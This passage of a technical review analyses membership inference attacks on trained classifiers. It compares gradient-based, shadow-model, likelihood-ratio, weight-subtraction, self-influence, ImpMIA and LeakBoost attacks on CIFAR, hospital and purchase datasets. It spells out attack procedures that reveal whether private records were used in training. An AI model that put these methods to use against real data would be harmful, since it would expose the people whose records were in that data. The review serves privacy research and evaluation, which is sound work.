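The decoder in the appendix has four outputs instead of five, possibly because the loss can be computed from the confidence, so the decoder could omit one of the two.

Next, the attacker computes the score for every record of interest and divides the records into two groups by spectral clustering. This method links similar records and separates them where the links are weakest. Because each record has only one score, this amounts to choosing a threshold. The attacker labels the group with the smaller average gradient norm as members.

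The procedure does not refer to membership until the last step. One number can summarise the five facts because they are usually correlated. A record with a low loss tends to have a correct and confident prediction, low entropy and a small gradient. The score therefore mostly measures how well the model fits the record, so non-members that are easy to predict will look like members, as they do in an attack that thresholds the loss.

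The clustering also needs a suitable mix of records. Nasr and colleagues test it on equal numbers of members and non-members, so two clusters make sense. If only one record in a hundred were a member, the method would still produce two clusters, but they would probably separate easy non-members from hard ones.

An unlabelled pool is easier to get than a list of known members. Someone with a city's patient records might have such a pool if one of the city's hospitals trained the model. But the pool in the experiments had an unusually high share of members. Its data sizes were the same as in the supervised attack, which for CIFAR-100 means 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members.

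### What the labels are worth

The table compares the three kinds of training on the same five targets, all with white-box access.

| Target model | Known members | Unsupervised | Shadow model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 71.2% | 64.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Texas hospital data | 68.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
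| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 71.0% | 68.2% |

Unsupervised training beat shadow training by 1 to 7 percentage points on every target and was at most 3.1 points worse than training with known members. This last gap is small, which suggests that much of what the supervised attack learns is the simple rule that members have low losses and small gradients.

The comparison probably understates how well shadow training can work. Nasr and colleagues trained only one shadow model each for the hospital data and Purchase100. *ML-Leaks* (2018) had shown that one can be enough for black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, however, an attack model trained on only one shadow model can learn patterns that depend on where features happen to be located in that network. Cretu and colleagues used ten shadow models for most of their targets, and their shadow attacks came closer to matching the supervised ones.

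Another problem with the CIFAR-100 results is that the target and shadow models each trained on 50,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images, so they must have shared at least 40,000. A real attacker with shadow data would not have most of the target's training set. It is hard to tell whether the overlap helped or hurt the shadow attack, since many of the shadow model's non-members may have been in the target's training set.

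### The cost in computation

Most of the attack's computation goes into gradients. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, but the attacker needs a separate gradient for every record on every version of the model. To train the attack on a federated AlexNet, the attacker computes gradients for 20,000 records on five versions. Zari and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.5 hours or more on a GTX 1050 Ti, a cheap graphics card. At that rate, the 40,000 gradients needed to train and test the attack on a standalone AlexNet would take a little over half an hour. Shadow training takes more computation because the attacker has to train each shadow model from scratch.

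The attack model is large for its task. In the federated experiments of Zari and colleagues, it took up between 527 and 1,405 megabytes and needed 0.7 to 1.9 billion multiplications. Their own attack, which uses only the target model's confidence in the true class at each observed epoch, took up about 1 megabyte and needed 6,660 multiplications. It was more accurate than the Nasr attack on CIFAR-100 but less accurate on Purchase100.

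These requirements would not stop a determined attacker of a small classifier, for whom getting suitable data is much harder than paying for the computation. They are a more serious obstacle with larger models. Language models with several billion parameters often have layers with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, or 16.8 million weights. With 1,000 kernels, the gradient component for one such layer would need about 524 million weights, 31 times as many as the layer itself.

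## Results on finished and fine-tuned models, and later checks

Nasr and colleagues attacked five finished classifiers in three ways, using the prediction vector alone, the layer outputs, and gradients. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each attack. The gap attack column is calculated from the training and test accuracies and is not part of their results.

| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Black-box | White-box, outputs | White-box, gradients |
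| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 99% | 44% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89% | 73% | 58.0% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 82% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital data | 81.6% | 52% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 100% | 80% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Hidden-layer outputs add at most 0.4 percentage points to the black-box accuracy. Gradients help on every target, with gains ranging from 0.9 points on the AlexNet to 6.6 on the DenseNet. The CIFAR-100 attacks had 10,000 test records, so the AlexNet gain is 90 extra correct guesses, and picking the best of 100 training epochs could produce that many by itself. The DenseNet gain is 660 guesses, which is too many to explain that way.

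The paper's introduction gives the black-box attack's accuracy on DenseNet as 54.5%, but the table gives 67.7%, and Nasr and colleagues do not explain the difference. With the lower figure, gradients add almost 20 points instead of 6.6. The lower figure is hard to accept as the best a black-box attacker can do, because the gap attack is right 59% of the time and needs only the model's predicted label.

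The gap attack also shows that some of the black-box attacks were weak. It beats the black-box attack on the AlexNet and on the hospital data, even though a black-box attacker who knows the true label could run the gap attack. *Stolen Memories* (2019) reports the same problem with shadow-model attacks, which often fail to beat the gap attack. On the hospital data, gradients beat the black-box attack by 5.3 points but the gap attack by only 3.5. The white-box attack is most convincing on the DenseNet and Purchase100, where it beats the gap attack by 15 and 13 points.

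### Does the number of parameters explain the gain?

Nasr and colleagues attribute the DenseNet's greater leakage to its capacity, since it has 25.62 million parameters and the ResNet has 1.7 million. They conclude that the generalisation gap is the wrong measure of leakage in the white-box setting.

The other results don't fit this explanation very well. The Purchase100 classifier has about 1.3 million weights, fewer than the ResNet, but gradients add 5.8 points on it and 2.1 on the ResNet. Capacity relative to the amount of training data fits a little better. The ResNet has 34 parameters per training record, Purchase100 about 66, the DenseNet 512 and the hospital classifier about 700. The ResNet gains the least, as expected under this explanation, but the other three all gain 5 to 7 points even though their relative capacity varies tenfold.

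The white-box attack is 10 points more accurate on the DenseNet than on the ResNet, and the black-box attack is 5.5 points more accurate. So more than half of the difference that Nasr and colleagues attribute to capacity is visible in the outputs.

Carlini and colleagues have better evidence that network size affects leakage, because they compared networks of the same design but different widths. In both families they tested, larger networks leaked more. They also found two CIFAR-10 models with identical generalisation gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. This supports Nasr and colleagues' view that the gap is a poor measure of leakage. But the attack was black-box, so the finding is not specific to gradients.

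### Attacking a fine-tuned model with both copies

In the next experiment, the owner trains a model on 60% of the training data, called D, and then fine-tunes it on the other 40%, called DΔ. The attacker has both versions of the model, as could happen when a company publishes a model and later an update. Nasr and colleagues are particularly interested in cases where D is public and DΔ is sensitive.

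The attacker tries to tell D, DΔ and non-members apart. The values in the gap attack column again follow from the reported accuracies, if the training accuracy covers both D and DΔ.

| Target model | Training / test accuracy | Gap attack | D or non-member | DΔ or non-member | D or DΔ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% / 39.8% | 80.1% | 75.4% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% / 64.3% | 67.9% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
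| Texas hospital data | 95.2% / 48.6% | 73.3% | 68.4% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Purchase100 | 100% / 77.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 64.4% |

For the original training data, the results are within half a point of those on the standalone models. The targets are different, so this comparison doesn't show how much the second copy helps the attack. The fine-tuned DenseNet has a test accuracy of 64%, compared with 82% for the published one, so it should be easier to attack. An attack on the final version alone would have shown how much the earlier copy helps, but Nasr and colleagues do not report one.

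The strangest result is the low accuracy in the last column, 58% to 64%. The first model was trained on D but not on DΔ, so telling the two sets apart is ordinary membership inference against that model, and an attacker with both copies could ignore the second. Attacks on standalone models of the same kinds were 68% to 75% accurate. Unless the first model was much less overfitted than those models, the attack model must have failed to use information that was available to it.

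The results on DΔ are also lower than might be expected. The attack finds DΔ records less accurately than D records on all four targets, and on the AlexNet and the hospital data it does worse than the gap attack, which uses one copy of the model and no gradients. The attack model is supposed to detect changes over time, and a DΔ record's loss should go from high to low during fine-tuning, while a non-member's should change much less.

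### Repeating the comparison with better black-box attacks

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) tested whether attacks that use gradients still have an advantage over stronger black-box attacks. It built classifiers on the three datasets in the same way as Nasr and colleagues. Its black-box attacks compare a simple measure of the prediction, such as a modified entropy, with a threshold, and use no neural network. The threshold can be different for each class.

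Against these attacks, the white-box attack led by only 0.5 points on the hospital data and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Jebreel and colleagues report that the CIFAR-100 classifier had 100% training accuracy and 83% test accuracy, the same as the DenseNet. If it is the DenseNet, then nearly all of the 6.6-point gain was due to the weakness of the black-box attack used for comparison. They add that Houmansadr, who helped design the white-box attack, found similarly close results in later work with Shejwalkar.

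On Purchase100, the white-box attack kept its whole advantage of 5.8 points, so gradients there seem to contain information that simple measures of the prediction don't capture. But the largest remaining gain is on the smallest network, which counts against the capacity explanation.

Rezaei and Liu tried to reproduce the CIFAR-100 results using the same published networks. Their main figures come from an attack on the confidence values, so they check the black-box column of the first table, not the gradient attack. They trained neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees as attack models and report the best. They gave the attacker the membership status of up to 80% of the records, which is more help than most attackers get.

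| Target model | Black-box accuracy in Nasr and colleagues | Accuracy in Rezaei and Liu | Members found | Non-members wrongly accused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.0% | 87% | 39% |
| ResNet | 62.2% | 61.7% | 88% | 64% |
| DenseNet | 67.7% | 66.7% | 98% | 65% |

The accuracies agree to within a point, which is good evidence that the correct black-box figure for the DenseNet is 67.7%, not 54.5%. Rezaei and Liu draw attention to the last column. The attack finds nearly every member of the DenseNet's training set, but only because it labels most records as members.

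Such an attack can look excellent if it is evaluated mostly on members. CIFAR-100 has five training images for every test image, and at that ratio the ResNet attack had a precision of 87%, while calling every image a member would give 83%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision was 58%, and with five non-members for each member it was 21%.

Rezaei and Liu also say that the best attacks barely beat the gap attack. For the DenseNet, they rely on a figure of 72% for the gap attack, but their own training and test accuracies give 58.6%. By the second figure, the confidence attack beats the gap attack by about 8 points on the DenseNet, though the two are within a point of each other on the AlexNet and the ResNet.

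The separate attack on gradient norms did better on the DenseNet. Among correctly classified images, it found 47% of the members with a false-positive rate of 8%. If one candidate in ten were a member, 40% of the images it flagged would be members, compared with 12% for the attack on confidence values. Balanced accuracy understates this improvement, but most of the flagged images would still be non-members. An attack using gradients with respect to the input image, which measure how the loss changes as the pixels change, also found 47% of the members, with a false-positive rate of 6%.

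The result did not hold for two published ImageNet classifiers with generalisation gaps of 7 and 8 points, where the attack on parameter gradients was 49% and 53% accurate. This attack used only seven summary statistics and a simple classifier, so a full Nasr attack might do better. Still, these two generalise best of the large models in these tests, so if white-box access posed a special danger to such models, it should have appeared here.

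### The likelihood ratio attack

All these comparisons use attacks that treat a low loss by itself as evidence that a record was in the training data. The likelihood ratio attack by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues instead tests whether the model does better on the record than models that never saw it.

The attack is a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the target model trained on the record and that it did not. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test at any given false-positive rate compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. Ideally the observation would be all of the model's parameters, but no one can calculate how probable a particular neural network is. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a single number, the model's confidence in the record's true class.

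1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data. Half of the samples include the record ("in" models) and half do not ("out" models).
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and notes the confidence p in the true class.
3. The attacker converts each confidence to φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the "in" values and another to the "out" values, by computing the mean and variance of each group.
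5. The attacker computes φ for the target model on the record and divides its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution. A ratio above the chosen threshold means "member".

Suppose the target assigns 98% to the true class of two photographs, giving both a φ of 3.89. The first is an unusual picture that models get right only if they trained on it. Its "out" values have a mean of 0 and its "in" values a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 1,900, so the picture is almost certainly a member. The second is an easy picture with an "out" mean of 4 and an "in" mean of 4.5. Its ratio is 0.84, which is slight evidence against membership. A loss threshold would classify both pictures the same way, since they have the same loss.

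The conversion in step 3 matters because confidences and losses do not follow a normal distribution, and the converted values roughly do. Carlini and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With only a threshold for each record, set from "in" and "out" models, the attack found 1.7% of members. Adding the conversion raised this to 1.9%, and adding the normal distributions raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target on shifted and mirrored copies of the image, like those the owner had used in training, raised it to 8.4%.

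On CIFAR-100, the full attack found 27.6% of members at the same false-positive rate. The entropy-based attack that had nearly matched the gradient-based attack found only 0.1% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100, although its balanced accuracy was only 4 to 5 points below the likelihood ratio attack's. The comparisons between white-box and black-box attacks rely on balanced accuracy, so they could miss equally large differences in how many members the attacks find.

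The attack takes a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets, which took roughly a day for CIFAR at about six minutes per model. They found little benefit beyond 64. In a version that needs less computing, the attacker trains only "out" models, before knowing which records to test, and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. This version found 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

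The attacker doesn't need any of the target's training data, as long as the shadow data comes from the same distribution. Guessing the wrong architecture weakens the attack only slightly. When the target was a ResNet-34 and the shadow models had a different depth, the share of members found fell from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong augmentation weakens the attack more, but white-box access reveals the architecture and not the augmentation.

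Even this attack may be less precise than it looks. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu imagine a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of training on private records. The company responds with non-members that closely resemble the disputed records, which it finds in public data, generates with a model, or makes by slightly altering other images. On these lookalikes, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu conclude that current attacks detect a memorised type of record but cannot reliably identify which record of that type was in the training data.

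Rezaei and Liu choose lookalikes that produce nearly the same features h in the target's last hidden layer. If the labels also match, the predictions p are nearly the same, and so is the last-layer gradient (p − e_y)hᵀ. An attacker using that gradient would probably make the same mistake. Gradients of earlier layers could still differ, but Rezaei and Liu did not test this with a gradient attack.

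### Gradient norms at low false-positive rates

When Carlini and colleagues used gradient norms in their attack, the AUC rose but detection at low false-positive rates did not. This can happen because the AUC averages over all thresholds. More than half of it comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where flagging a record is weak evidence that it was in the training data. If gradients mainly help to rank doubtful records, they raise the AUC without helping the attack confidently identify more members.

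This is the most direct evidence against a practical benefit from gradients, but it concerns only one number per record, which can already be largely computed from the prediction. The Nasr attack uses the whole gradient of several layers and learns which patterns matter. Carlini and colleagues did not run that attack, and they list the value of gradient access at low false-positive rates as an open question in their conclusion. Nasr and colleagues plot true-positive against false-positive rates only for a few classes of the AlexNet, and they report neither rate in their main comparison.

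Later papers claim that their white-box attacks beat the original one. For example, *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (2022) reports higher balanced accuracy on the same three architectures with only two fitted parameters.

### Targets that overfit less

All five targets in the first table have training accuracy 16 to 55 points above their test accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues, in their 2026 review of black-box attacks, call a model overfitted if this gap exceeds 10 points. Nasr and colleagues say their results show that "even well-generalized models" are vulnerable, but the DenseNet, the best CIFAR-100 model they knew of, has a gap of 18 points. Overfitted targets are common in the field. Among the 37 combinations of attack and dataset for which Jebreel and colleagues could calculate the gap, 27 exceeded 10 points.

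*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) measures how much this matters for the likelihood ratio attack. It trains each target in the usual way, then with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more augmentation and dropout. A third version is fine-tuned from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of members the attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using 256 shadow models, with the target's test accuracy in brackets.

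| Dataset | Usual training | Stronger measures against overfitting | Same, starting from an ImageNet model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% (93.6%) | 2.7% (94.1%) | 0.5% (97.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% (69.3%) | 3.1% (68.2%) | 2.4% (83.6%) |
| Purchase100 | 4.5% (94.9%) | 0.8% (93.2%) | not tested |
| German traffic signs | 0.3% (98.7%) | not tested | 0.1% (98.9%) |

Accuracy falls by at most 1.7 points and often rises. The last column also uses a newer architecture, so not all of the change comes from pre-training. The attack tests only for the fine-tuning data, so an ImageNet picture used in pre-training might still be detectable.

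The remaining accusations are also less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with the stronger measures, the attacker set the threshold on shadow models to get a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When 10% of candidates were members, 91% of the accusations were correct, and this fell to 67% when 1% were members. Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds produced rather different lists of accused records, although the ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable.

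These results weaken the strongest remaining evidence that gradients help, the 5.8-point gain on Purchase100. Nasr and colleagues trained their Purchase100 classifier on 20,000 of the 197,324 available records and got a test accuracy of 80%. The 2026 classifiers were trained on about half of the records. With ordinary training, they reached 95% and had a generalisation gap of 5 points instead of 20. Nobody has shown that gradients add anything on a Purchase100 model this good. The 2026 study doesn't settle the matter, because it tests only black-box attacks and relies on earlier papers when it describes the gains from white-box access as marginal.

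The generalisation gap in accuracy can still be misleading, even for black-box attacks. The usual CIFAR-10 model has a gap of only 6 points, but its average loss is 71 times higher on test images than on training images. With the stronger measures, this ratio falls to 1.9, while the accuracy gap only shrinks to 5 points. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd (2025) predicts the success of the likelihood ratio attack from the target's training and test losses, without shadow models. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, the predicted share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. This is accurate enough to distinguish a model that exposes a quarter of its members from one that exposes very few, but the error is larger than most of the differences between well-trained models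 in the table above.

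## Other ways to use a model's parameters

An attacker who knows no members has to train the attack model on shadow models, and what it learns about their hidden layers often does not carry over to the target model. *Stolen Memories*, by Leino and Fredrikson, explains why and proposes an attack that compares the target's weights with those of a second model. Later attacks use the parameters in other ways, for instance to work out which records could have produced them.

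### Why hidden units do not line up

The inputs and outputs of a network have fixed meanings. In any two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the seventh input is the same pixel and the third output is the same class, but the hidden units have no fixed order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. So unit 12 might respond to wheels in a shadow model and to blue sky in the target. An attack model that learned on the shadow model to treat a high value of unit 12 as a sign of membership would then apply that rule to the wrong feature in the target.

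Cretu and colleagues looked for the cause by training copies of a small CIFAR-10 network that each differed from the target in one respect, then measuring how far the first-layer weights ended up from the target's. Changing only the random starting weights gave a distance of 12.1, about the same as shuffling the target's own filters (11.8). Changing the order of the training batches gave 3.4, and using entirely different training images gave 5.1. An attacker who knows the starting weights can therefore train shadow models that roughly line up with the target. Attackers usually know these weights when the target is a fine-tuned public model.

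### Comparing the target with a proxy

Leino and Fredrikson base their attack on how an overfitted model uses features. Suppose celebrities wear sunglasses in 10% of their photographs, but one celebrity wears them in 30% of their training photographs. The model may learn to treat sunglasses as evidence for that person. A photograph of that person in sunglasses is therefore somewhat more likely to be a member of the training set, even if the model would have classified it correctly without that evidence.

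The simplest case is a one-layer classifier. Assume that within each class y, every feature x_j follows a normal distribution, independently of the other features. Its mean is μ*_yj in the population and μ̂_yj in the training set, and its variance σ_j² is the same in both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a record came from the training set are w_y · x + b_y, where

w_yj = (μ̂_yj − μ*_yj) / σ_j²

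and b_y is a constant for the class. The attacker doesn't know these means. But under the same assumptions, the best classifier has the weights μ̂_yj / σ_j², so the target's weights contain the training means. The attacker trains a proxy model in the same way on other data, which gives an estimate of μ*_yj / σ_j². Subtracting one from the other gives the attack:

w = W_target − W_proxy

The constant b is likewise the difference between the two models' constants. If sunglasses have a weight of 1.2 in the target and 0.4 in the proxy, then w is 0.8 for that feature. Sunglasses in a picture (x_j = 1) then multiply its odds of membership by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

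A deep network needs a few more steps, because the two models must use the same features.

1. The attacker runs its own data through the target's lower layers and keeps the features that enter the last layer.
2. The attacker trains new last layers on these features (ten of them in the experiments) and averages their weights. The target and the proxies now have identical inputs, so their weights line up.
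3. The attacker subtracts the weights and applies the result to the features of the record of interest.
4. For earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear, the attacker replaces the weights with the average gradient of the class score along a straight line from zero to the record's features.
5. A small network, which the attacker trains on shadow models, combines the scores from all layers.

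In a second version, a small neural network learns how to compare each pair of weights, instead of subtracting them. Neither version needs known members, but the attacker must know the training procedure and have data from the same distribution. In these experiments, the attacker had twice as much data as the target's owner.

The table gives the accuracy of both versions on six of the nine real datasets.

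| Dataset | Training / test accuracy | Gap attack | Black-box shadow models | Subtracted weights | Learned comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.8% / 98.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Adult (census records) | 86.1% / 84.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Breast cancer | 98.7% / 94.4% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| Hepatitis | 99.7% / 81.0% | 59.5% | 55.3% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
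| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% / 66.4% | 66.6% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.7% / 31.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 87.2% |

The largest gains over shadow models are about 7 points on MNIST and 6.5 on hepatitis. The hepatitis gain is mostly due to the shadow models performing poorly, since the gap attack is only 2.3 points behind. The MNIST result is more interesting because that model barely overfits. On Adult, where the model also has a small generalisation gap, the black-box attack did best.

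Leino and Fredrikson also attacked one-layer models that were trained on artificial data and were 100% accurate on both training and test records. The attack was right 60.5% of the time when the model had 100 training records and 55.0% when it had 400. A model can therefore leak membership information without any generalisation gap, but the leakage shrinks as the training set grows because the training means approach the population means.

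To increase precision, the attacker calibrates the threshold for each class. It scores its own held-out records, which it treats as non-members, and sets the threshold at, for example, the 99th percentile of their scores. With this step, the learned version of the attack reached at least 75% precision on all the image models, including MNIST. Raising the threshold of the black-box shadow attack sometimes lowered its precision.

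A precision of 75% with equal numbers of members and non-members means the true-positive rate is three times the false-positive rate. If only one candidate in ten were a member, precision would fall to 25%. The threshold may also be too low, because the attacker trained the proxies on the same held-out records, and a record that a proxy has seen gets a lower score than an unseen non-member would.

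### Putting shadow models in the right order

Cretu and colleagues tried another solution, reordering the shadow model's units. For each unit in the target model, they found the most similar unit in the shadow model, by comparing either weights or responses to 500 records, and moved it to the same position. This raised the AUC of the attack on the second-to-last layer's outputs from chance level to 0.813, as good as an attack trained on known members.

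They also tested the subtraction attack on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Its AUC was 0.708, compared with 0.726 for ordinary shadow training on similar features and 0.805 after reordering. They suspect that a proxy in which only the last layer is retrained doesn't reproduce what the whole target memorised. This doesn't test the full attack, since Leino and Fredrikson found that combining layers worked much better than any single layer on their image models.

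The features in this test are the products V_yk h_k, where V_yk is a last-layer weight for the true class and h_k is the hidden feature it multiplies. Apart from a constant, these products sum to the score for the true class. Cretu and colleagues used them alongside the outputs and gradients that Nasr and colleagues had used. The table gives the AUC of attacks on the last layer by an attacker who knows some members.

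| Target model | Outputs only (black-box) | Outputs and gradients | Outputs, gradients and products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.637 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Texas hospital data | 0.880 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Purchase100 | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.757 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.597 | 0.685 | 0.693 |

White-box access helps on every target in the table, with the same known members in each column. The Tiny-ImageNet gain is inflated because the black-box attack there does worse than the gap attack. That model has 63% training accuracy and 32% test accuracy, which gives the gap attack an AUC of 0.65.

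Cretu and colleagues say the products contain membership information that gradients lack, but the products are probably just easier for the attack model to use. The last-layer gradient is (p − e_y)hᵀ, so anyone who has it and the prediction p can recover h, and the weights V are the same for every record.

In their fairest test of white-box access, both attackers have the same ten shadow models and no known members. On the small CIFAR-10 network, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the black-box attack found 7.2% of members, the white-box attack 7.8%, and the white-box attack with reordered units 12.3%. On the hospital data, the white-box attack did better than the black-box attack only with reordered units. The AUC was 0.859 for the black-box attack, 0.857 for the white-box attack, and 0.878 for the white-box attack with reordered units.

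Gradients and hidden features beat outputs under these conditions. But the CIFAR-10 target is badly overfitted (99.9% training and 67.5% test accuracy), and ten shadow models are few. The likelihood ratio attack did about as well as the black-box attack here, but would probably do better with more shadow models.

### Self-influence

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training record counted slightly more. In *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, Cohen and Giryes use it to estimate a record's effect on its own loss:

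I = −gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the per-record gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If H has only diagonal entries h₁, h₂ and so on, the score is −(g₁²/h₁ + g₂²/h₂ + …). The sum in parentheses is a squared gradient norm that gives more weight to flatter directions. With a gradient of (0.1, 0.1) and curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the second direction contributes 100 times as much as the first.

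Members have small gradients after training, so their scores are close to zero. The attacker calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and its score lies between two thresholds, which the attacker fits on known members and non-members. The Hessian H of a network with 11 million parameters would have over 10¹⁴ entries, so Cohen and Giryes estimate H⁻¹g without constructing H. This takes 0.66 seconds per record on a ResNet-18, compared with 0.22 milliseconds for a black-box attack.

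They compared the attack with three black-box ones. The table gives balanced accuracy against ResNet-18 models trained on 25,000 images without augmentation.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Attack model on outputs | Distance to decision boundary | Self-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 92.7% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 87.7% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 96.4% |

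All the attacks that need fitting used known members, so the comparison is fairly even. The black-box attack model performed best on two of the three datasets. Self-influence usually did better on smaller training sets. With 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, for example, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the best black-box attack. On models trained with augmentation, plain self-influence did worse than a baseline in most cases. A version that averages the gradient over altered copies of the image again performed best, but it takes about 16 seconds per record.

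Balanced accuracy does not show how often self-influence mislabels non-members. On the CIFAR-10 model in the table, the attack labelled 45% of them as members. *ImpMIA* tested the augmented version on three datasets at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The attack found at most 0.05% of members, although its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.92. That test used a rougher estimate of the Hessian and no known members, and it treated scores near zero as the sign of membership. The poor result is still unsurprising, because easy non-members also score near zero.

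### Rebuilding the parameters from gradients

Many developers train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the total loss to keep the parameters small. At a minimum of this sum, the overall gradient is zero, which means that

W = −(1/λ) × (sum of ∂L/∂W over the training records)

The parameters are thus a combination of the members' gradients, and non-members play no part in it. The attack in *ImpMIA* relies on a similar result for training without weight decay. Let g_i be the gradient of record i's margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. For certain networks that classify every training record correctly, further gradient descent brings the direction of the parameters close to

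W = Σ c_i g_i

where no coefficient c_i is negative, and only the training records nearest the decision boundary have positive ones. This tendency is called implicit bias, because the loss itself contains nothing that requires it.

The attacker has a pool of candidates and does not know which are members.

1. The attacker discards candidates that the model misclassifies.
2. For each remaining image and its mirror image, the attacker computes the margin gradient.
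3. The attacker divides the parameters into blocks of about 150,000. In each block, it searches for coefficients that make the combined gradients point in the same direction as the parameters.
4. The attacker combines each candidate's coefficients across the blocks. A high result suggests membership.

This attack requires no shadow models, known members or training settings, but the pool has to contain a good part of the training set. A company that suspects someone trained a model on its data might have such a pool. The attack took 12 to 16 hours on one H200 graphics processor, compared with about 48 hours for the 256 shadow models of the likelihood ratio attack.

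The table gives the share of members that the likelihood ratio attack (listed first) and ImpMIA (listed second) found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Both were tested on ResNet-18 models with 25,000 training images. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker lacks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.3% / 1.5% | 24.3% / 9.7% | 7.6% / 3.7% |
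| The training settings | 2.6% / 1.5% | 13.9% / 9.7% | 5.8% / 3.7% |
| Non-members from the right distribution | 1.9% / 2.1% | 12.7% / 11.6% | 3.7% / 3.3% |
| Both of these, and the share of members | 0.6% / 2.8% | 7.9% / 14.9% | 2.3% / 5.3% |

The black-box attack clearly outperforms ImpMIA when the attacker knows everything, and still outperforms it when the attacker lacks only the training settings. ImpMIA is clearly better only in the last row. There, the pool contains 25,000 members, 5,000 non-members from the same dataset and 50,000 images from elsewhere. Most of the non-members therefore break the same-distribution condition of the membership game, and an attack can score well partly by recognising images from a different dataset. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a plain loss threshold rises from 0.59 in the first row to 0.76 in the last.

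ImpMIA finds more members in the last row than in the first, although the attacker knows less. One reason is that a false-positive rate of 0.01% allows five errors among 55,000 non-members but only two among 25,000. Training its shadow models on the mixed pool also hurts the likelihood ratio attack, though a careful attacker might avoid doing so.

When the pool contained only 10% of the training set, both attacks found 3.0% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. ImpMIA therefore suits someone who has most of the training data mixed with other material and does not know how the owner trained the model. Its results are not evidence that parameters generally reveal more than outputs.

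### Probing with a synthetic image

All these attacks examine how the model processes the record itself. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) replaces the record with an artificial image. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels for 80 to 120 steps, until the image produces hidden activations similar to the record's. The attacker then runs an existing attack on the image. GLiR, by Leemann and colleagues, works best. It treats the gradients of members and non-members as two normal distributions with different means and computes a likelihood ratio.

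The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. The baseline is the best of four other white-box attacks, including self-influence and GLiR on the original image.

| Target model | CIFAR-10 training / test accuracy | Best other attack | LeakBoost | CIFAR-100 training / test accuracy | Best other attack | LeakBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
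| Small vision transformer | 72.1% / 67.6% | 1.0% | 11.8% | 59.8% / 37.8% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet | 94.0% / 80.1% | 1.3% | 20.2% | 73.9% / 39.7% | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| DenseNet | 98.5% / 89.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 88.4% / 60.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
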